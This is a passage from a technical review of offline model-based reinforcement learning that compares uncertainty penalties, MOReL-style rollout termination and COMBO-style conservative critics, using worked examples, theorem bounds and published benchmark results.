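Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied the method to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their version, MOPO-PPO, replaces soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains on fresh rollouts and keeps each change to the policy small. In their dynamics model, a shared recurrent network processes the last 32 steps, and five separate output heads each predict the next observation. The penalty is the variance of the five mean predictions, so MOPO-PPO does penalize disagreement. Because the penalty is a variance rather than a standard deviation, its $\lambda$ is not comparable with the earlier ones.

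In a test where the robot had to follow commanded walking and turning speeds, with data from an expert controller, Li and colleagues trained policies at several values of $\lambda$:

- At 0.5 and below, the policy earned high rewards in the model and failed under the real dynamics, where the robot collided with things or could not walk.
- At 1.0, the imagined reward rose steadily, uncertainty stayed under control, and the robot walked.
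- At 2.0 and above, the robot mostly stood still or made small, useless movements, because standing is something the model predicts well.

The workable range is narrow, with failure on both sides within a factor of two. Li and colleagues list the need for task-specific tuning as a limitation.

They also trained a policy without a physics simulator, using about an hour of data from the physical robot (180,000 transitions), and ran it successfully on the hardware. One reason it worked, according to their appendix, is that all the data came from an expert controller and included no falls or collisions. The model therefore had to be accurate only within a narrow range of good behaviour, and the penalty kept the policy inside that range. This demands less of the penalty than the relabelled tasks, where the agent had to leave the recorded behaviour to succeed.

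In September 2026, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) reported a partial reproduction. The paper rebuilt the offline pipeline because the released code covered only online training and came without a dataset. On the paper's ANYmal data, the released model predicted no better than a constant guess at the average. The paper used its own model to train MOPO-PPO policies at several values of $\lambda$, then compared each policy's reward in imagination with its reward in a physics simulator.

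Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model and visited more uncertain states. As $\lambda$ rose, the gap between imagined and simulated reward shrank, as Li and colleagues had found, but the imagined reward also fell. A small gap shows that the agent predicts its reward accurately, which it can do even when the robot stands still. The reproduction therefore supports the claim that the penalty reduces model exploitation, but choosing $\lambda$ by the gap alone would favour policies that do nothing. Kim and Sreenath ran into a similar problem when they filtered imagined trajectories by uncertainty alone. The filter was too conservative, and they got better results by also requiring a high return.

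### What stays exposed

The penalty works only as well as $u$ tracks the model's errors, and $u$ is lowest where the networks are confident, whether or not they are right. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes more generally that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often degrade such methods. Suppose all the networks had extrapolated the same way at Gap and predicted the same safe landing, each with a small spread. Then $u$ would be near zero, no reasonable $\lambda$ would help, and Gap would keep its 19. Lu and colleagues' correlation of about 0.6 for exploiting policies on HalfCheetah suggests that such cases are common enough to matter, since optimizing for high returns favors errors that the penalty misses.

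Errors outside the dynamics are a separate matter. With $u$ as the dynamics disagreement and $\lambda=5$, the learned values in the five-action example become:

| Action | Learned Q without penalty | Learned Q with penalty | True Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gap | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Unlabelled | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Mislabelled | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Edge | 28 | 28 | 5.5 |

Only Gap has moved. Unlabelled and Mislabelled lead to states that the model predicts correctly, so a charge for doubtful dynamics leaves their false rewards in place. (MOPO's own network also outputs the reward, so in practice its $u$ can respond to some doubt about rewards.)

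The penalty does not affect Edge either, and the agent still chooses it. The theorem still holds, because it concerns the policy that truly maximizes the penalized return in the model. Edge is worth 5.5 in both the model and reality. The critic's estimate of 28 is an error, and the proof assumes that no such error remains once training ends. A better dynamics model would not help, because it would drive $u$ towards zero, leaving nothing to counter the critic's errors. Sims and colleagues found that MOPO fails even when the true dynamics replace the learned ones.

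## What changes if the rollout stops in unknown states?

A penalty on the predicted reward lets a rollout continue past an uncertain step. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published at about the same time as MOPO, in effect ends the rollout there. It divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. An unknown pair sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a low reward at every step.

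### The detector and the HALT state

An unknown state-action detector divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. It labels a pair known if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be within a total variation distance $\alpha$ of the true next-state distribution. All other pairs count as unknown, including any that the model predicts well but without that guarantee. More data near an unknown pair, or a representation that generalizes better, can make the pair known.

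The agent then trains in a pessimistic copy of its model:

- At a known pair, the next state comes from $\hat T$ and the reward is the ordinary one.
- At an unknown pair, the agent receives the ordinary reward once and moves to HALT.
- In HALT, every action leads back to HALT and pays $-\kappa$.

HALT is therefore worth $-\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. In the five-action example, take the dynamics disagreement as the detector, with a threshold of 1 and $\kappa=10$. Gap's disagreement of 3 exceeds the threshold, so its value becomes

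$$1 + 0.9\times\frac{-10}{1-0.9} = 1-90 = -89.$$

The other four actions show no dynamics disagreement and keep their learned values, so the agent still chooses Edge, as it did under MOPO's penalty. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOReL, like MOPO, assumes the reward function is known.

The division of states into known and unknown predates offline learning. R-MAX, an online algorithm, treats unknown states as maximally rewarding so that the agent explores them. MOReL penalizes them instead, because an offline agent can't learn anything by visiting them.

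### What the theorem guarantees

Let $\eta(\pi)$ be a policy's real return and $\eta_p(\pi)$ its return in the pessimistic model, and set $\kappa=r_{\max}$. Let $T$ be the number of steps before the policy, acting in the real environment, first takes an unknown action, with $T=\infty$ if it never does. Leaving out a term for errors in the distribution of starting states, Kidambi and colleagues prove

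$$\eta(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]\;\le\;\eta_p(\pi)\;\le\;\eta(\pi)+\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

The pessimistic model's errors are asymmetric by design. It can overestimate a policy's value only through small errors at known state-action pairs, but it can underestimate the value by much more if the policy soon reaches unknown ones.

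The proof uses an intermediate problem that follows the real dynamics at known pairs and moves to HALT after unknown ones. The same policy produces identical runs in this problem and in reality until step $T$. From then on, HALT gives a reward of $-r_{\max}$ per step, for a total of $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, while the real total could be as high as $+r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at most $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is discounted by $\gamma^T$ because it arises only after $T$ steps. No real reward is lower than HALT's, so the policy's return in the intermediate problem is never higher than its real return. Replacing the real dynamics at known pairs with the learned ones then adds the $\alpha$ term to both bounds, since runs under the two dynamics diverge with probability at most $\alpha$ at each step.

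Applying the left side to the best policy $\pi^*$ and the right side to the learned policy $\hat\pi$ gives the result that matters for a user. If the agent optimizes perfectly inside the pessimistic model, then

$$\eta(\pi^*)-\eta(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha+\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T^*}\big],$$

where $T^*$ is the hitting time of the best policy. Take $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, so that the factor in front of the last term is 200. If the best policy first meets an unknown state at step 100, the term is about 73. If it does so at step 500, the term is about 1.3. If its very first action is unknown, the term is 200, the largest shortfall possible, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

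This bound depends only on when the policy first enters an unknown state, so it is tighter than one based on how much time the policy spends in unknown states. Suppose the best policy enters unknown territory at step 500 and stays there. The bound based on time spent, which Kidambi and colleagues include for comparison with earlier work, allows a loss of 131, compared with 1.3 for the bound based on first entry.

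They also show that no offline method could do much better in the worst case. Their example is a chain of states with a reward at the far end. The dataset contains the start and end of the chain, but not the actions that connect them. Any policy has to guess those actions, and reaching the reward takes so long on average that discounting removes nearly all of its value. A better algorithm would not prevent this loss, because the dataset lacks the necessary information.

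The $\alpha$ term is as loose as the earlier bounds. At these settings, a model error of one percent allows a shortfall of 396, nearly twice the largest possible shortfall. The detector also can't work as defined on the standard benchmarks, because the total variation distance there is always at its maximum, so every action would count as unknown. Kidambi and colleagues' experiments use ensemble disagreement instead, which the theorem doesn't cover.

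### Termination, truncation and the price of leaving

HALT needs a low reward, or the agent may seek it out. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal 50 steps away. At $\gamma=0.99$, the return for walking to the goal is −39.5. If an unknown action ended the episode, the agent could take one immediately for a return of −1, so it would learn to head for the nearest place where its model is unreliable. If HALT instead gives −1 per step forever, the return for entering it is −100, and the agent walks to the goal.

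Where rewards are positive, ending the rollout already penalizes the policy, because it loses the rewards it would have collected later. Kidambi and colleagues used mostly tasks that give positive rewards for forward speed, and found that the size of the added penalty made little difference as long as it was zero or below. Their practical version ends the rollout with a single negative reward instead of using a permanent HALT state. That reward is the lowest in the dataset minus an offset (50 for Hopper and 100 for Ant).

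How a rollout ends can matter more than where. Here is Gap under four rules for what follows the doubtful step:

| After the doubtful step | Calculation | Value of Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation: stop and add the critic's estimate | 1 + 0.9 × 20 | 19 |
| Termination: stop with no further reward | 1 | 1 |
| Termination after one reward of −10 | 1 + 0.9 × (−10) | −8 |
| HALT: −10 at every later step | 1 + 0.9 × (−100) | −89 |

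Truncation gives no protection here, because the critic's estimate for the imagined landing replaces the missing steps. It does keep later errors from accumulating, and some methods use it instead of a penalty. Plain termination gives Gap its true value of 1 only because the worst next state in the example is worth 0.

The literature doesn't consistently distinguish truncation from termination. Kidambi and colleagues describe MOReL's rollouts as truncated, and *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* classes MOReL as a truncation approach, although its rollouts terminate in the sense used here. Readers can tell which one a method uses by checking whether its training target still includes a value for the state after the stop.

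### Stopping or charging

When a rollout stops at an uncertain step, the model's predictions beyond that step don't affect the plan's value, whereas with a penalty they still do. If the model in the example predicted a landing worth 40 instead of 20, and the agent could choose only Road or Gap, Gap's learned value would be 37. A reward penalty with $\lambda=5$ would subtract 15 and leave 22, so the agent would jump. With HALT, Gap would still be worth −89, so the agent would take the road.

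Which agent does better depends on whether the model is right. If the landing really is worth 40, the penalized agent earns 37 and the agent with HALT earns 10. If the jump fails and leads to a state worth 0, the penalized agent earns 1.

The penalty can be too small because it depends on the uncertainty at one step, while the gain from a wrong prediction depends on all the reward the agent collects in the rest of the imagined rollout. For example, a model may wrongly predict that a robot reaches a familiar state from which it can collect high reward. Every later step is then easy to predict and incurs no penalty, so the agent keeps collecting reward that it could never have reached. In theory $\lambda$ is large enough to cancel this gain, but in practice designers tune it to far smaller values. Stopping the rollout removes all of the later reward, however large.

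Lu and colleagues suggested combining the two methods by penalizing individual steps without ending the rollout, because a rollout can recover from a spike in prediction error. In one Hopper rollout they examined, some predictions were wrong close to the data and some were accurate far from it. Stretches far from the data tended to follow a spike, as if the bad prediction had moved the robot into an unfamiliar state.

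A critic trains on one stored step at a time, so it can still learn from the accurate steps in such a stretch. The harmful step is the one with the spike, because it links the earlier states to a state they don't lead to. This argument is weaker for MOReL, which trains its policy on whole rollouts of 400 or 500 steps. In a rollout that long, one false link can credit an early action with hundreds of later rewards.

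### Errors in the threshold

To detect unknown states in practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and measured the largest distance between any two of their mean predictions. They computed this disagreement for every state-action pair in the dataset and set the threshold at the mean disagreement plus $\beta$ standard deviations. They tuned $\beta$ in steps of 5, from zero up to the value at which the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the data.

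The best evidence on how much the threshold matters is a test on Hopper in which rollouts ended at unknown states with no extra penalty. Its thresholds were multiples of the largest disagreement in the dataset.

| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
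| No stopping | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With a strict threshold, the model's predicted return is lower than the robot's actual return, and the agent also learns a worse policy. Kidambi and colleagues attribute this to rollouts ending abruptly, which makes optimization slow or noisy. With a loose threshold, the predicted return is higher than the actual return, and the excess is 846 when rollouts are not stopped in unknown states. The best result comes at a threshold of 1.0, where the two returns nearly agree.

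Their advice is to lower the pessimism if optimization inside the model is difficult, and to raise it if the policy's return in the model is well above its real return. Someone with only a dataset can follow the first part but not the second, because measuring the real return requires running the policy in the real environment.

False alarms do more harm when they stop the rollout than when they incur a penalty, and a longer rollout is more likely to contain one. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless steps, independently of one another, only 1.8 percent of 400-step rollouts reach the end. A penalty would only slightly lower the reward at each flagged step. False alarms are likely because Lu and colleagues found several disagreement measures, including MOReL's, imprecise about the worst errors.

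The five-action example shows both kinds of error in extreme form. At a threshold of 4, Gap counts as known and keeps its full 19, even though its disagreement is only slightly below the limit. A reward penalty with $\lambda=5$ would still have subtracted 15. If the threshold is so strict that all five actions count as unknown, each is worth its immediate reward minus 90. Road, Gap and Edge are then worth −89, and Unlabelled and Mislabelled −84. The agent picks one of the two actions whose predicted rewards are false, because only immediate reward now distinguishes the actions.

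Other researchers have had trouble reproducing MOReL's results. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MOReL's long rollouts, about half the length of a real episode, are achievable only with extensive tuning of the threshold. Its implementation scored 27.0 on Hopper medium, compared with the 95.4 that Kidambi and colleagues reported, and 16.4 on Walker2d medium, compared with 77.8. On HalfCheetah medium it scored 72.1, higher than the original 42.1. The two implementations may differ in other ways, so the threshold is probably only part of the explanation.

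### Using both

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) combines a graded penalty with stopping the rollout. Its method, MC-ETM, also replaces the usual Gaussian dynamics model with an energy-based one. This model takes a state, an action and a proposed next state, and outputs a number, the energy, which is low if the proposal is plausible. To predict the next state, the method starts from a guess and adjusts it in small, noisy steps towards lower energy.

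An energy-based model helps where outcomes change abruptly, such as when a foot touches the ground. If similar jumps in the data sometimes clear a gap and sometimes fall short, a network that minimizes average squared error predicts a landing in mid-air. An energy-based model can assign low energy to both real outcomes and high energy to the mid-air one.

The model learns by comparing each recorded next state with decoys. Decoys made from random noise are easy to reject and teach the model little about where the data end. Fang and colleagues therefore compress each recorded next state to 5 or 10 numbers, change those numbers slightly, and use the results to make decoys that resemble real states.

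If the energy is still above a threshold after the adjustments, the pair lies outside the data, so the rollout ends and the next state's value is set to zero. The paper calls this truncation, but it is termination by the definition used here.

The penalty uses an ensemble of five energy models, each of which samples ten possible next states. For model $i$, let $\bar q_i$ be the critic's average value over its ten samples, with zero for any sample above the energy threshold. The critic's target is

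$$r-\lambda\,\mathrm{std}_i(\bar q_i)+\gamma\,\mathrm{mean}_i(\bar q_i).$$

The penalty therefore measures disagreement about value, so it is zero when the five models predict different landings that are all equally good. If their average values for Gap's landing were 40, 40, 20, 0 and 0, the mean would be 20 and the standard deviation 17.9. With $\lambda=1$, Gap's target would be $1-17.9+18=1.1$, close to its true value.

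Fang and colleagues removed one part at a time on three D4RL datasets:

| Dataset | Full method | No stop | No penalty | Decoys from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 107.0 ± 1.1 | 93.5 ± 5.9 | 69.3 ± 21.1 | 98.7 ± 3.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 92.7 ± 0.7 | 89.5 ± 2.3 | 66.0 ± 11.7 | 86.7 ± 1.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 76.9 ± 0.6 | 73.6 ± 1.7 | 54.9 ± 5.3 | 70.4 ± 2.1 |

The penalty matters more than the stop. Removing the penalty lowers scores by 22 to 38 points and makes runs much less consistent, while removing the stop lowers scores by 3 to 14 points. Fang and colleagues explain that stopping doesn't remove every bad sample, so the policy still exploits errors just inside the threshold. Their rollouts are also only five steps long, so a stop has little to cut off. The system was tuned with both parts, which probably exaggerates the loss from removing either one, but that alone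 is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the losses.

The theoretical support is weaker than the experimental support. Fang and colleagues bound the loss by the accumulated penalty at state-action pairs below the energy threshold, plus $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the probability that the best policy ever leaves that region. Unlike MOReL's bound, this one does not discount late exits. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a best policy that is certain to leave at step 500 adds 200 to this bound but would add 1.3 to MOReL's.

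One of their lemmas also states that stopping can never make a policy look better than it is. This is false when stopping is worth zero and the remaining rewards would have been negative, as they are for the robot that gets a negative reward for every step. Their code replaces any negative next-state value with zero. This does little harm on locomotion tasks, where good policies have positive returns, but in a task where every value is negative, the agent would choose actions by immediate reward alone.

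The energy tracks prediction error well on HalfCheetah medium, with a correlation of 0.79, but the unfamiliar samples in that test came from adding noise rather than from a policy that exploits the model. The threshold still needs tuning. On Walker2d, Fang and colleagues used −5 for medium, 5 for medium-replay and −10 for medium-expert. They recommend the 95th percentile of the training data's energies as a default, which flags 5 percent of recorded steps. If the flags were independent, 77 percent of five-step rollouts through states like those in the training data would finish, but almost no rollout as long as MOReL's would.

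## Can values be lowered on imagined data without measuring uncertainty?

Reward penalties and early stopping both use an estimate of where the model is likely to be wrong, such as predicted spread, ensemble disagreement or energy. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced conservative offline model-based policy optimization, which does not use such an estimate. The method leaves the imagined rewards and rollouts unchanged but trains the critic on them differently, pushing $Q$ down on state-action pairs from the model's rollouts and up on pairs from the dataset.

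The idea comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a model-free method. CQL adjusts $Q$ only at recorded states, lowering it for actions that aren't in the data and raising it for actions that are. COMBO also lowers $Q$ at states that the model generates.

### The critic's loss

In each round of training, COMBO's critic minimizes

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{d}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d_f}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

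where $y=r+\gamma Q(s',a')$ is the usual target. The squared term is ordinary critic training. The first term is the new one, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The loss averages over three distributions:

- $\rho(s,a)$ is how often the current policy visits a pair when it runs inside the learned model, with later visits discounted.
- $d(s,a)$ is how often the pair occurs in the dataset.
- $d_f(s,a)$ is the mixture on which the critic trains, with a fraction $f$ from the dataset and the rest from rollouts. If the current policy generates the rollouts, $d_f=f\,d+(1-f)\,\rho$.

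Suppose the critic is a table with a separate entry for every pair. The entry for $(s,a)$ then contributes $\beta(\rho-d)\,Q+\frac12 d_f\,(Q-y)^2$ to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\beta(\rho-d)+d_f\,(Q-y)=0$, and so

$$Q(s,a)=y-\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}.$$

Each backup therefore subtracts a penalty that depends on how often the policy visits a state-action pair compared with how often the data contain it. The formula doesn't include the model's accuracy at that pair. $Q$ falls if the policy visits the pair more often than the data contain it, and rises if the policy visits it less often, because the penalty is then negative.

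The penalty is also bounded. It lowers the value of a state-action pair that is missing from the data by $\beta/(1-f)$, whether the policy visits it often or rarely, and raises the value of a recorded pair that the policy never visits by $\beta/f$. At $\beta=5$ and $f=0.5$, both amounts are 10, so a single backup can't remove an overestimate larger than 10, although penalties at successive steps add up.

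A neural critic shares parameters across pairs, so lowering $Q$ on an imagined pair also lowers it on similar recorded ones, where the objective raises $Q$ and so opposes the change. The practical version also differs from the formula, which uses only the policy's own actions. It samples ten actions per state from the policy and from a uniform distribution, and lowers $Q$ most for the actions where it is highest.

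### One backup in the five-action example

Suppose $\beta=5$, $f=0.5$, and the policy currently favours Gap and Unlabelled, which the dataset hardly contains. For Gap, $d_f$ is $0.5\times0.01+0.5\times0.4=0.205$, and the penalty is $5\times0.39/0.205=9.5$.

| Action | Policy frequency | Data frequency | Learned Q | Change | Q after one backup | True Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.10 | 0.58 | 10 | +7.1 | 17.1 | 10 |
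| Gap | 0.40 | 0.01 | 19 | −9.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Unlabelled | 0.40 | 0.01 | 15 | −9.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Mislabelled | 0.05 | 0.20 | 15 | +6.0 | 21 | 3 |
| Edge | 0.05 | 0.20 | 28 | +6.0 | 34 | 5.5 |

COMBO lowers the values of Gap and Unlabelled by the same amount, although the model is wrong about the landing for Gap and the reward for Unlabelled. The penalties on uncertain dynamics left Unlabelled at 15. COMBO lowers it because the action is rare in the data, whatever the source of the error.

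For the same reason, COMBO can't avoid penalizing an unseen action that is good. If the jump did reach a landing worth 20, Gap's true value would be 19, but the backup would still cut it to 9.5. An agent choosing between Gap and Road would then take Road and get 9 less than it would have from Gap.

COMBO raises the estimate for Mislabelled, which was already 12 too high, because the dataset contains its false reward many times. It also raises the estimate for Edge, because the dataset covers that action well and the error lies in the value of the next state. The agent still chooses Edge.

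These numbers hold only for one set of policy frequencies, and the policy changes during training. Suppose it now takes Edge nine times in ten and divides the rest equally among the other actions. With the same learned values, the formula gives 21.6 for Edge, 22.8 for Mislabelled and 19.2 for Road, so Mislabelled replaces Edge as the highest-valued action, and both are bad. Increasing $\beta$ does not easily fix this. At the original frequencies, Road overtakes Edge only when $\beta$ exceeds 85, and that happens because Road is so common in the data, not because its estimate is correct.

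### How poor was the uncertainty estimate?

The case for abandoning uncertainty rests partly on a test of MOPO's estimator, the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. Yu, Kumar and colleagues ran the test on halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle, the two tasks with recomputed rewards. They rescaled the estimates and the model's true errors to between 0 and 1, then fitted a straight line to predict the error from the estimate. They concluded from the fits that the estimator could not predict the error accurately, and suggested that this might be the main reason uncertainty-based methods did worse than COMBO on such tasks.

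This evidence covers one estimator on two tasks and doesn't include ensemble disagreement, which MOReL uses. A straight line is also a demanding standard, since an estimator can rank errors well without being proportional to them. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, MOPO's formula ranked errors better than it predicted their size. Its linear correlations with the true error were 0.41 to 0.55, so a straight line would explain at most about 30 percent of the variation in the error. The largest gap between two mean predictions did somewhat better, with linear correlations of 0.52 to 0.62.

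The evidence that poor estimates cause poor policies is weaker still. On halfcheetah-jump, MOPO did no better even with a penalty equal to the model's true prediction error, so poor estimates are unlikely to explain COMBO's advantage there. Lu and colleagues were unsure whether COMBO's gains came from avoiding bad uncertainty estimates, implementation details or a general limitation of penalized models. Their tuned reward penalties roughly matched COMBO's average on the D4RL robot tasks.

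Besides using a different penalty, COMBO usually draws half of each training batch from the dataset, while MOPO draws 5 percent. The test shows that a designer shouldn't treat MOPO's $u$ as a calibrated measure of error, but it doesn't show that uncertainty estimates are useless.

### What the proofs require

COMBO's lower bound concerns an average. Let $\nu$ be the average of $(\rho-d)/d_f$ over the pairs that the policy visits in the model:

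$$\nu(\rho,f)=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}.$$

$\nu$ is never negative. At $f=0$, the mixture $d_f$ equals $\rho$, so the sum reduces to $\sum(\rho-d)=1-1=0$. As $f$ rises, $d_f$ shrinks wherever $\rho>d$, which makes the positive terms larger. It grows wherever $\rho<d$, which brings the negative terms closer to zero. So $\nu$ is positive whenever the batch contains some real data and the policy's visits differ from the dataset.

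Repeated backups subtract $\beta\nu/(1-\gamma)$ from the policy's estimated return. Sampling error from the finite dataset and error in the learned model can offset this reduction. If $\beta$ is large enough, the reduction outweighs both errors, and the estimated value, averaged over starting states, is no higher than the true one. A small $\beta$ is enough if the errors are small and $f$ gives more weight to the more accurate source.

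The bound doesn't hold for every state separately. In the example, $\nu$ is 1.26, so values fall by 6.3 on average over the actions that the policy takes, and rise by 6.3 on average when actions are weighted by their frequency in the data. (The two amounts are always equal at $f=0.5$.) Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that COMBO, unlike CQL, raises values on average across the dataset, and present this as a sign that it is less conservative. Raising these values helps when the recorded rewards are right, but adds to the error when they are wrong, as for Mislabelled.

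They also acknowledge that the required $\beta$ may be large. On HalfCheetah, total variation is always at its maximum of 1, so with rewards of 12 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, the worst-case model error in the proof is $2\times0.99\times12/0.01=2{,}376$ per step. Setting $f=0.5$ halves that error, and $\nu$ can't exceed 2, so $\beta$ must be at least 594 for the proof to hold. The experiments used values between 0.5 and 5. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, but these robots have infinitely many of both.

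A second result compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with $\pi_b$, the policy that collected the data. It requires a sufficiently large $\beta$ and a positive gap in expected penalty, meaning that $\nu$ for $\hat\pi$ exceeds $\nu$ for $\pi_b$ by at least some $C>0$. Then, with high probability,

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\eta(\pi_b)-f\cdot(\text{sampling error})-(1-f)\cdot(\text{model error})+\frac{\beta C}{1-\gamma},$$

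with constants and smaller terms left out. The last term is positive because of how the agent chose $\hat\pi$. It maximizes estimated return minus penalty, so it accepts a policy with a higher penalty only if the extra return covers the difference.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues argue that the gap is usually positive, because the model is fairly accurate for the policy that produced its data, so that policy's imagined visits resemble the dataset. They add that raising $\beta$ can then make the last term outweigh the errors. But $C$ shrinks as $\beta$ rises, because a stronger penalty pushes $\hat\pi$ back towards the data. The extra return is also bounded, so $\beta C$ cannot exceed $2r_{\max}$. At $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the last term is at most 200, while a model error of one percent at $f=0.5$ already contributes a loss of 198.

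Changing the fraction $f$ moves the result between a typical model-free bound ($f$ near 1), which is weakened by scarce data, and a typical model-based bound ($f$ near 0), which is weakened by a bad model. A designer can choose $f$ to rely more on the data or the model, whichever is more reliable, but has to judge that without a formula. Yu, Kumar and colleagues leave choosing $f$ automatically from the model's error to future work.

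### Choosing β without the simulator

MOPO and MOReL relied on test scores from the simulator to set their penalties. COMBO's rule for choosing settings uses only the dataset and the model. The designer trains with several settings, computes $\mathbb{E}_\rho[Q]-\mathbb{E}_d[Q]$ for each, and keeps the setting with the lowest result. A low result means that the critic does not assign higher values to imagined behaviour than to recorded behaviour.

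The candidates for $\beta$ were 0.5, 1 and 5. Yu, Kumar and colleagues compared 0.5 with 5 on nine D4RL datasets, and the rule picked the better-scoring value every time. These three cases show how much depends on it:

| Dataset | Score at β = 0.5 | Rule's value at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 5 | Rule's value at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium | 1.9 | 51.5 | 81.9 | −1,991.2 |
| Hopper medium | 75.0 | −740.7 | 97.2 | −2,035.9 |
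| Hopper medium-replay | 89.5 | 37.7 | 28.3 | 107.2 |

The rule also chose correctly in six further comparisons, all on the medium datasets for Hopper and Walker2d. These covered the policy that generates the rollouts, the states on which the penalty acts, and $f$. Narrow datasets generally need a larger $\beta$ than varied ones, but there are exceptions such as Hopper medium-expert, where $\beta = 0.5$ scored 111.1 and $\beta = 5$ scored 75.3.

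The difference of 2,036 between average values on Hopper medium is far too large to reflect actual returns. The best Hopper agents in the MOReL test earned about 3.6 per step, which at $\gamma=0.99$ gives a discounted value of at most 360. Even if the figure includes the factor $\beta=5$, dividing by it still leaves 407. The critic was evidently no longer estimating returns, yet it still ranked actions well enough to produce a good policy. Fifteen correct choices are good evidence that the rule works on these robots, but the theory about lower bounds doesn't explain why.

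### Penalizing imagined data unequally

COMBO penalizes accurate imagined data as heavily as inaccurate data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argued in *DOMAIN* that this wastes the accurate data. Their method keeps the form of COMBO's backup but replaces $\rho$ with a weight that grows with the model's estimated error.

DOMAIN estimates the model's error by training two classifiers to tell recorded data from imagined data. One takes the state, the action and the next state as input, and the other takes only the state and the action. If including the next state makes a transition much easier to recognize as imagined, the model has probably predicted something the environment would not produce. Comparing the two classifiers gives an estimate of $\hat T/T$, the next state's probability under the model divided by its probability under the environment. Where this ratio is small and data are plentiful,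 the penalty can become a bonus.

Liu and colleagues say DOMAIN works without uncertainty estimation, and its penalty does not use ensemble spread. But the classifiers still have to estimate the model's error where the dataset has few or no real transitions to compare, which is the difficulty COMBO was designed to avoid. The ratio also concerns only the next state. At Unlabelled, the model predicts the next state correctly, so DOMAIN would tend to lower the value less than COMBO would. The reported gain on D4RL averaged 1.8 percent, which is small for the added complexity.

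Park and Lee (2024) propose another method, LEQ, in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*. The critic trains in the usual way on recorded data, but on imagined data it gives more weight to targets below its current estimate than to targets above it. It therefore learns a lower expectile, a kind of average weighted towards bad outcomes. Suppose half of the sampled predictions for Gap give a target of 19 and half give 1. The ordinary average is 10. If low targets count nine times as much as high ones, the critic settles at $0.1\times19+0.9\times1=2.8$.

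LEQ never calculates an uncertainty, but the amount it subtracts depends on the spread of the sampled targets. If every network in the ensemble predicts the same false landing, the critic keeps the full 19. LEQ also lowers the value when the spread comes from real randomness, such as a die with known odds. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* groups COMBO and LEQ as penalties that rely on epistemic uncertainty. That description is roughly right for LEQ but wrong for COMBO, whose penalty would be the same if the model were perfect and the visit frequencies did not change.

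Park and Lee's strongest results are on AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. Earlier model-based methods scored near zero on these tasks, while LEQ matched or beat model-free methods. When a reward is hundreds of steps away, neighbouring states have almost equal values, so a rough penalty can easily reverse their order. LEQ's performance is partly due to its targets, which combine predicted rewards over ten-step rollouts and so depend less on the critic's own estimates. Removing either these targets or the lower expectile hurt performance.

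### Conservative critics in planning

All the methods so far train a policy in advance. A planner instead uses the model at the moment of decision. It imagines many action sequences of $H$ steps, scores each one, and carries out the first action of the best. The score is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r_t+\gamma^H\,\hat Q(s_H,a_H),$$

so the critic matters only at the end. *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (2024) uses a search of this kind to compensate for inaccurate $Q$-values. The longer the plan, the more the discount shrinks an error in the end value, but a longer plan also relies on more of the model's predictions.

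*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes offline planners that combine a learned model with a policy trained to imitate the data and a conservative value function. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026) tested a planner with a conservative critic on tasks that the agent had not trained on. They trained the critic with CQL because a planner may choose actions that aren't in the data, and an ordinary critic may overestimate their value. Adding the critic's value estimate at the end of each plan generally worked better than planning with predicted rewards alone, most of all at short horizons. Longer horizons also helped but took more computation.

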